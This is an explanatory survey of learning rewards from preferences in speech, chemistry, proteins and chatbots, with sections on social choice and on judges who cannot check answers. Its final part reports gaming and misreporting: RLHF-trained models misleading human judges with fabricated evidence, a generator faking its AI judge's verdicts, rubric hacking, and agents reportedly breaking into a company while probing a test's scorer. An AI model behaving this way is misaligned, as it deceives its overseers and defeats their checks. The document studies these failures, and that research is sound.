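A speech generator has a more definite task than a music generator. It should say the given words, often in a particular person's voice, and software can check both. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) based the reward entirely on a speech recogniser, with no human judgement. They combined the share of characters the recogniser got wrong with the probability it gave to the correct text. The probability helps because most samples contain no recognition errors, so the error rate alone would often give every sample in a group the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

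This training cut the speech generator Llasa-1B's recognition error rate in Chinese from 7.7% to 1.3%, but listeners noticed no significant improvement in naturalness. With CosyVoice2, which started with far fewer errors, ten native speakers per language rated the speech as more natural after training, and the English average rose from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5. A drop in recognition errors is therefore a poor predictor of how natural people will find the speech.

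*FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added two more rewards. One compares the generated voice with a recording of the target speaker. The other is a predictor of audio quality that its developers had trained on listeners' ratings of recordings, and it is the only part of the reward learned from people's opinions. Training with a single reward often raised that reward but lowered the others. The researchers therefore divided each reward by its standard deviation, so that none dominated just because it varied more, and added the results with chosen weights.

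Wang and colleagues also measured voice similarity with a second model, not used in training, to check whether the generator had merely exploited the comparison it was trained on. With CosyVoice 3 in Chinese, similarity rose from 0.830 to 0.859 on the training measure and from 0.777 to 0.804 on the second model's measure. Ten native speakers per language also preferred the trained versions of both generators tested.

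In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained their generator, Audio8-TTS, with GRPO on recognition accuracy and speaker similarity. Neither measure captures rhythm and delivery very well, so in a second round they added the score from a learned critic of realism, which compares each sample with a human recording of the same sentence.

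The critic learned from a blind study in which listeners compared six open speech systems. All six used the same sentences and the same voice, so that preferences for a particular voice wouldn't affect the choices. The researchers ranked the systems from these choices and put human recordings at the top. They trained the critic on four of the systems, and it placed the other two at about the right level. The critic's model of human judgement is still fairly coarse, because the training treats every sample from a higher-ranked system as better than the corresponding sample from a lower-ranked one.

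A critic trained this way might just learn to recognise each system's sound. Cai and colleagues therefore made extra versions of each sample with progressively shorter pauses and trained the critic to score each version lower than the last. They also penalised differences between the systems' scores once all the pauses were removed. This part of the reward comes from the researchers' assumption about natural rhythm rather than from listeners. It could encourage the generator to produce longer speech, so they added a penalty for samples more than 35% longer than the human recording.

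The average recognition error in nine languages fell from 5.41% to 5.01% in the first round of GRPO and to 4.86% in the second. In another blind study, listeners rated the model about the same before and after the first round, but substantially higher after the second. Cai and colleagues don't report how much higher, or how many listeners took part. Still, the result suggests that the critic contributed something that accuracy and similarity alone had not.

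### When the generator copies too much of a good example

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, wanted a generator to produce Cantonese speech that suits older adults. Because older adults tire quickly when asked to compare samples, the researchers recorded healthcare professionals who knew the audience instead of collecting rankings. The professionals read texts in two styles, one intended for older adults and one like a neutral news broadcast. The researchers then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to score the first style higher.

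The professionals spoke slowly, and GRPO against the fixed reward made the generator's speech much too slow. The average silence per sample rose from 5.4 to 11.5 seconds. Eight listeners aged 66 to 83 rated the fine-tuned generator 3.55 out of 5 before this training and 2.70 afterwards.

Han and colleagues then kept adding the generator's latest samples to the reward model's training data, ranked below the professionals' recordings. The reward model could now learn that excessive pauses distinguish the generator's speech from the professionals'. After a further stage with more varied texts, the average silence was back to 5.4 seconds and the rating reached 3.78. The professionals' recordings scored 3.45, but with eight listeners and ten samples per system, this is weak evidence that the generator had surpassed them.

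### Molecules that chemists prefer

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, so a generator can produce molecules one token at a time. But it is hard to write a formula for what makes a molecule a promising starting point for a drug. Experienced chemists often rely on intuition about which structures are worth pursuing.

Choung, Vianello and colleagues tried to learn this intuition in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Nature Communications, 2023). Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis chose the molecule they preferred from each of a series of pairs. The researchers used more than 5,000 of these choices to train a network that gives each molecule a score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network's predictions improved from about 0.6 with 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 with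 5,000, so additional comparisons were still useful.

The researchers then used the score to steer a generator towards molecules that chemists would favour. This follows the same pattern as RLHF, with experts in place of ordinary users. But the score reflects only what chemists think of a structure on sight, so a molecule they like may still be toxic or fail to act on its target.

Later work has also asked chemists to correct predictions of a specific property. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) addressed over-optimisation against property predictors, which can lead a generator to molecules that later fail in the laboratory. The researchers selected the molecules whose labels would most reduce the predictor's uncertainty, asked experts to assess them and retrained the predictor, which then made more accurate predictions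 for generated molecules. As in Han and colleagues' speech experiment, judging the generator's own samples helped to correct the reward.

### Proteins ranked by experiment

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a generator can also write one token at a time. People can't reliably tell which of two chains will form the more stable protein, so laboratory measurements provide the ranking. *Aligning protein generative models with experimental fitness via Direct Preference Optimization* (Widatalla, Rafailov and Hie, 2024) applies this idea to ESM-IF1, a pretrained model that proposes amino-acid chains for a given three-dimensional shape. The shape is the prompt, different chains are the samples, and measured stability determines which chain is preferred.

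Suppose three variants of one protein, A, B and C, have measured stabilities of 1, 2 and 3.5 kilocalories per mole. Ranked from most to least stable, they are C, B, A, and DPO can train on this ranking directly. The ranking discards how much larger the gap between C and B is than the gap between B and A, but it lets developers use data from experiments whose scales differ, as long as they compare only variants measured in the same experiment.

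For molecules, the target is a physical property, so a comparison has a right answer even when the measurements are noisy. If two variants differ by 0.3 kilocalories per mole and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring each variant once ranks them correctly about 76% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each raises this to about 92%. For music, more votes give a better estimate of what most listeners prefer, but listeners can disagree with the majority without being wrong.

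Researchers can also test the generator's new designs in the same way. In *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning*, Blalock, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) trained a protein generator on laboratory measurements, then made some of its designs for CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein. Some were brighter than any CreiLOV variant previously reported. A measured property can still be an incomplete goal, since a more stable enzyme, for example, may catalyze its reaction less effectively.

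### What a new domain needs

One requirement is that someone or something can compare samples without too much time or expense. Listening to two 20-second clips takes at least 40 seconds, so MusicRL's 300,000 comparisons represent more than 3,300 hours of listening. The same number of comparisons between complete five-minute songs would take 50,000 hours. Google could spread the work over a large number of users who wanted the music anyway. Researchers who depend on a few dozen chemists can't spread the work that widely, so they have to choose their comparisons more carefully.

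Building the reward model on a pretrained model greatly reduces how much it must learn from comparisons. Without one, MusicRL's reward model learned nothing useful from 285,000 comparisons. Cai and colleagues trained only about 3 million parameters of their critic and took the rest from a frozen speech model a hundred times larger. The generator also needs good pretraining because, as they acknowledge, reinforcement learning can't teach it speech patterns it never produces.

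Training also requires many new samples, and Liu and colleagues note that these take much more computation to generate with diffusion and flow-matching models than with language models. Wang and colleagues could generate 512 speech samples in each round partly because CosyVoice 3 needs only ten denoising steps. With proteins, generating a new sequence takes little computation, but making and measuring the protein is expensive, so a reward model mainly saves laboratory work.

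Finally, developers need a measure of quality that training hasn't used. It can be a panel of listeners, a second similarity model or a new laboratory measurement, but it shouldn't share the reward model's errors. In Han and colleagues' first experiment, a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to reject the version that older listeners liked less.

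## Whose preferences does the reward represent?

A reward model gives each output one number, so it can't record that two people want different things. Collecting more comparisons averages out judges' mistakes, but it won't remove a split between people who like short answers and people who like long ones.

### A slight majority against a strong minority

Suppose 60% of judges slightly prefer answer A, each gaining 1 unit of benefit from getting it instead of answer B, and 40% strongly prefer B, each gaining 5 units from getting it instead of A. If everyone chooses consistently, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. Training would therefore favour A, even though A brings 60 units of benefit per hundred people and B brings 200.

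Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical case of this kind in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users get slightly better answers, but poorer students miss information they need to work out how to afford college.

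It isn't obvious that strength of preference should always count. Adding up benefits assumes that one person's gain can be compared with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Three groups in a cycle

A majority's preferences can be circular even when no individual's ranking is. For example, suppose people fall into three equal groups. The first ranks the outputs A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

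Each output wins half of its comparisons overall, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward. With a KL penalty, the best generator is then the reference model, which produces A 60% of the time in the toy case. The judges' two-to-one majorities don't affect the result.

If the groups instead make up 34%, 33% and 33% of judges, A's reward is about 0.01 higher than B's. Without a penalty, the best generator then produces only A, although 66% of judges prefer C to A.

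### The reward as a Borda count

Both examples follow from a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the judge is or which criterion they applied. They prove that a reward model trained on such choices ranks outputs by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, an output's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other outputs.

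The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose judges compare every pair equally often and a fraction $p_{ij}$ prefer output $i$ to output $j$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}$$

The fitted rewards therefore match each output's total wins, but not necessarily its result against any particular rival. A higher reward means a higher total on the left, so ordering outputs by reward is the same as ordering them by total wins. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any set of rewards.

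Suppose 60% of judges rank the outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Most judges rank A first, so A beats each rival, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time. If judges had compared only A and B, A would have received the higher reward, so including C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order.

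There is a decent case for B, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% of judges put A last. But the outcome depends on which outputs the judges happened to see. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about reward models in general. A score measures an output against the others in the training data, so the generator that supplied those outputs influences the score.

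Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would get the highest reward.

A reward model that follows Borda counts still ranks outputs by average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every output. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons. When people always choose the output they prefer, a 60–40 split looks the same whether the minority cares a great deal or hardly at all.

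### Criticism from social choice theory

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers who fit a reward model are already making such a decision, without examining the rule they use. They illustrate how much the rule matters with 23 voters:

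| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs here resolves a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, so B wins.

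Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can't meet all three of these conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always gets their way. The Borda count breaks the second condition, as adding C to the comparison of A and B showed. Conitzer and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to choose a rule deliberately, since each has different weaknesses.

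In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when a reward model computes a weighted sum of fixed features, training it with the Bradley–Terry loss can make it rank one output above another even though every judge prefers the second. The same weights score every output, so fitting judges' disagreements about other pairs can reverse a unanimous preference. The trained model can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when different weights would match the majority on every pair.

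Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another. It is less clear how often the failures occur in practice. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, which gives a real reward model much more freedom to fit the judges' choices. Elections also have a fixed list of candidates, whereas *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, citing Dai and Fleisig, that a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes while developers are still collecting data. A guarantee about the outputs judges ranked may not hold for new ones.

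### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a method can serve people on average. They define distortion as the highest average benefit a generator could achieve divided by the average benefit the trained generator achieves, and they look for the population that maximizes this ratio. In their model, each person's benefit from an output lies between 0 and 1, and a person prefers output $x$ to output $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u_x-u_y))$, where $u$ is the benefit and $k$ measures how consistently people choose.

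Inconsistent choices can help, because people make more mistakes when they care less. In the first example, suppose the strengths of 1 and 5 are differences in Bradley–Terry reward. The majority then picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority picks B 99% of the time. A wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward.

Some loss remains possible whatever the method. If each person supplies one comparison, the worst-case distortion is at least

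$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

With $k=1$ this bound is 1.08, so no method can guarantee more than 92% of the achievable benefit. With $k=5$, where people choose a perfect output over a worthless one 99% of the time, the limit falls to 39%.

For large $k$, the worst case for RLHF without a KL limit on drift from the reference model is at least about twice as bad as this minimum. With that limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with $k$, or without bound if developers choose comparison pairs in certain ways. DPO has the same problem because it has the same optimum in this analysis. These are worst cases over all possible populations and reference models, so they don't measure how much benefit an ordinary chatbot loses.

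### Rewards with a spread

One proposed answer is to predict a range of rewards for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model returns an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that output $i$ beats output $j$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 1 between the averages predicts a win rate of 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. The model can therefore explain a close vote by giving the outputs similar averages or large spreads. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward values.

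The researchers tested both reward models on a public dataset in which judges had compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They mixed the two sets and removed the labels showing which criterion applied. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training.

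| Reward model | Comparisons used | Harmful reply preferred (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Average and spread, cautious score | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

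The cautious score is the first percentile of the predicted distribution, a value that the reward should exceed 99% of the time. Both models that predict a distribution did worse than the ordinary one until the researchers switched to this score. The distributions also showed that the data mixed two criteria. In the average-and-spread version, the output explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture.

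A cautious score gives up some of what most people like in order to avoid what a few strongly dislike. That makes sense when a reply might contain dangerous instructions, but on a contested political question it would probably favour bland answers. The spread also doesn't show which people disagree, so it can't help a generator give them different answers. The researchers only tested how the reward models scored prepared replies and did not train a generator against those models.

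### Separate rewards for groups or persons

If developers know who is asking, they can train a separate reward model for each group, or even each person. In the first example, one group would get A and the other B, so both would get what they prefer.

This requires much more data, and few users would supply the about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than guessing. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a three-stage method that starts from a pretrained language model, trains a general reward model on fewer than 200,000 ordinary comparisons, and then continues training on a smaller specialised set.

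In one experiment, ChatGPT answered 13,000 questions as an expert in each of four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. For a business reward model, the business expert's answer counted as better than the others, and likewise for the other fields. This gave 52,000 comparisons. Specialised training could weaken a reward model's ability to rank answers in general. Training it first on more varied general comparisons helped preserve that ability, as did adding a next-token loss on the preferred answers.

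No person expressed any of the specialised preferences, so the experiment tests whether a reward model can learn four styles of answer. That is easier than learning from a few choices what a particular person wants. Personal rewards would also not settle disagreements over how a chatbot should treat people other than its user, such as whether it should help a user harass someone.

### Nash learning: winning comparisons without a reward

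Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose to drop the reward for each output. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a preference model that reads two outputs together and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This can represent a cycle, which single scores can't. They then look for a generator that no rival can beat more than half the time:

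$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. To approach it, the training program samples one output from the generator and another from an opponent, such as a blend of the current generator and the original one. The preference model estimates the probability that the generator's output would be preferred, and the program uses that estimate as the reward in a policy gradient update.

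For the three equal groups in a cycle, the solution is to produce A, B and C a third of the time each. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, the probabilities change only slightly, to 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, whereas maximising the reward without a penalty would produce A every time. Gölz and colleagues also show that Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion, with or without a limit on drift.

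It still doesn't account for strength of preference when people choose consistently. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the solution is a single output exactly when that output beats every other by a majority. In the first example, the generator would therefore always produce A, and the minority who strongly prefer B would never get it. It would also always produce A for the judges in the table of Borda counts, although 40% of them rank A last. Developers also lose the single score per output that makes it easy to choose the best of many samples.

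*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes reflecting each group's preferences in proportion to its size. In the first example, a strictly proportional generator would produce A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Compared with always producing A, this would raise the benefit per hundred people from 60 units to 116, but it would also raise the share of answers that go to someone who preferred the other one from 40% to 48%.

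Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts, with another language model as the judge. A test with one AI judge can't show whether the method would better satisfy a divided public.

### Who the judges are

All these methods depend on whose choices developers collect. Suppose 80% of one group prefers A to B, but only 30% of another does. If the first group supplies 90% of the comparisons, A wins 75% of them and gets a reward 1.10 higher than B's. If it supplies 20%, A wins only 40% and gets a reward 0.41 lower, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The ordinary loss also weights every comparison equally, so a judge who completes ten times as many as another has ten times the influence.

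Conitzer and colleagues list the usual sources of judges: Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge and websites built for a particular study. They suggest choosing judges the way some governments choose citizens' assemblies, by drawing a sample that represents everyone the system will affect. The people affected could also elect representatives or pass their vote to someone they trust.

The InstructGPT and MusicRL experiments gave some evidence that a reward learned from one group of judges can also reflect the preferences of new judges, but neither measured how the judges' choices differed from those of the wider public.

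### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model's preferences come from the pretrained language model it is built on as well as from the judges. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of pretrained model affects which values the reward model rewards. They studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used each one to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

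Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma reward models did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma models included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement for Llama models. When one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to "Freedom".

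The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training. Christian and colleagues used the idea behind DPO's implicit reward to work out what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. They took the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each word and gave more weight to words that either model was likely to produce. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

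To rule out differences in training as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 or more, the gap largely disappeared. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text.

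A likely explanation is that most comparisons provide little evidence about whether freedom matters more than love, so the reward model relies on associations from pretraining. A KL penalty would not correct this, because the reference model also has values from its own pretraining. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, and the researchers measured reward scores without training generators against them. It is therefore uncertain how much of the difference would appear in a chatbot's ordinary answers.

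## Does the pattern still work when people cannot judge the samples?

A ranking reflects only what the judge noticed. If judges can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one, the reward model learns to score proofs by whatever did sway them, such as a clear layout or a confident tone. The generator can then earn more reward by making its proofs more convincing without making them more correct. New comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts the judges' rankings poorly, but they don't help here because the judges would make the same mistake again.

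In the toy case, suppose B is correct and C is wrong but better written. A judge who spots C's error picks B, and a judge who misses it picks C 80% of the time. If half the judges spot the error, C wins 40% of comparisons and gets a reward 0.41 lower than B's. If only one judge in ten spots it, C wins 72% and gets a reward 0.94 higher. So a wrong answer can gain reward just because its error becomes harder to find.

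### Wrong answers that convinced their judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

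The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages. The programs had no learned reward, and instead each received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem. These tests imitated the few simple ones that human judges tend to write.

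People then judged outputs for 250 problems per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table gives percentages, and its last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
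|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. Both the original and trained models made up evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model's evidence was more plausible and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

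Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length during training, so the generator couldn't have known the answer to most questions. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so a persuasive guess was the best the generator could offer.

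Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell during training, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original fall. Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges with no time to check it. Withholding the passage from the reward model is a reasonable way to study weak judges, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the generator.

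The human judgements are still good evidence that people approved more of these models' mistakes, but weak evidence about how often standard training produces such models. The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected only about 30% of problem descriptions.

Two other studies found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common in a test about marketplace products. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded generators only for changing a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the average number of fabricated claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six after 100 training steps.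 That reward is more extreme than a preference for good answers, but the result shows that a generator will readily invent facts when it is rewarded only for its effect on the receiver.

### Rankings by another model

A language model can judge the samples in place of people, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used RLAIF to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Instead, people wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution.

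1. The model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to each request.
3. A judge model reads a principle and both answers, and gives a probability $p$ that the first answer fits the principle better.
4. Developers fit a reward model to these probabilities, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and run reinforcement learning as usual.

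In the Bradley–Terry loss, a probability of 0.8 from the judge model has the same effect as an 80% majority of human judges.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared generators trained on AI labels with generators trained on human labels, and they did about equally well on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI labels improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the judge was the same model that training started from. Having the judge score samples directly during training worked better than first training a reward model on its labels. People can judge all three tasks themselves, so the results show that AI labels can save human effort on these tasks but leave open whether they work where people can't check the answers.

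People still supply the principles, and the judge learned what counts as a good answer from human text and usually from human preferences too. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that the generator is now learning from one model's approximation of what people want, including that model's blind spots. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a trained model that refused to give correct answers it was able to give, because its judge had treated answers of that kind as doubtful.

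A judge model is also easy to fool on questions it can't answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On its own, the judge answered 67% of the problems correctly. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

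Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that imitated the judge's verdict. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, as in ordinary preference ranking, the generator exploited the judge sooner.

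*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges of school mathematics were also easy to exploit, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions rather than showy tricks.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a checklist for each prompt. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual version:

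$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $i$ applies and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose an answer to a question about chest pain is judged on whether it tells the user to call an ambulance, which has weight 4, and on six minor criteria, which have weight 1 each. An answer that meets only the minor criteria gets 0.6, while an answer that says only to call an ambulance gets 0.4. Meeting easy criteria can thus make up for missing the critical one. Some developers therefore give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

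In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers during training. Three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts against the same rubrics.

With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria the generator had just begun to earn credit for. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, counted claims the answer had only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic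 instead of the required fact.

Training with a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original in 86% of comparisons. Without the rubrics, the same three judges preferred the original in 78%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

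An automated system wrote these rubrics. Experts might write better ones, though in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, 76% of the weight also goes to things an answer should contain. All the judges were language models, and the researchers trained only one generator per setting, so the size of the loss and the judges' preference for the shorter answers might not hold for human readers.

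Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without an expensive panel. They put the rubric into the generator's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the generator would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the generator learns what the rubric requires. Within each run, changes in the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, at the point when the panel's scores stopped improving.

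Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one method that randomly drops some criteria at every training step, so that the generator doesn't keep training against the same list. Its own method repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

### Rewards from a check

A verifiable reward doesn't require judging quality. When Kenton and colleagues replaced their AI judge with an answer checker, accuracy on new problems reached 77.3%, compared with a peak of 72.6% with the judge.

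People still choose the problems and supply the answers or tests, so the generator can learn from them only what the check covers. The programming reward in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was a check of this kind, and two easy tests were not enough. A check of the final answer also gives full credit for a lucky guess or an invented derivation. Learning slows down when the program rejects a correct answer because of how the generator wrote it.

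The difference between training problems and new ones was also much larger with the checker than with the AI judge. Kenton and colleagues could not explain this, but it means that an accurate check doesn't guarantee that improvement carries over fully to new problems. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* notes that some generators have improved even after training on random or incorrect rewards, so a higher test score doesn't prove that the generator learned what the check was meant to teach.

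Agents can also target the scorer itself. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### Judges with help

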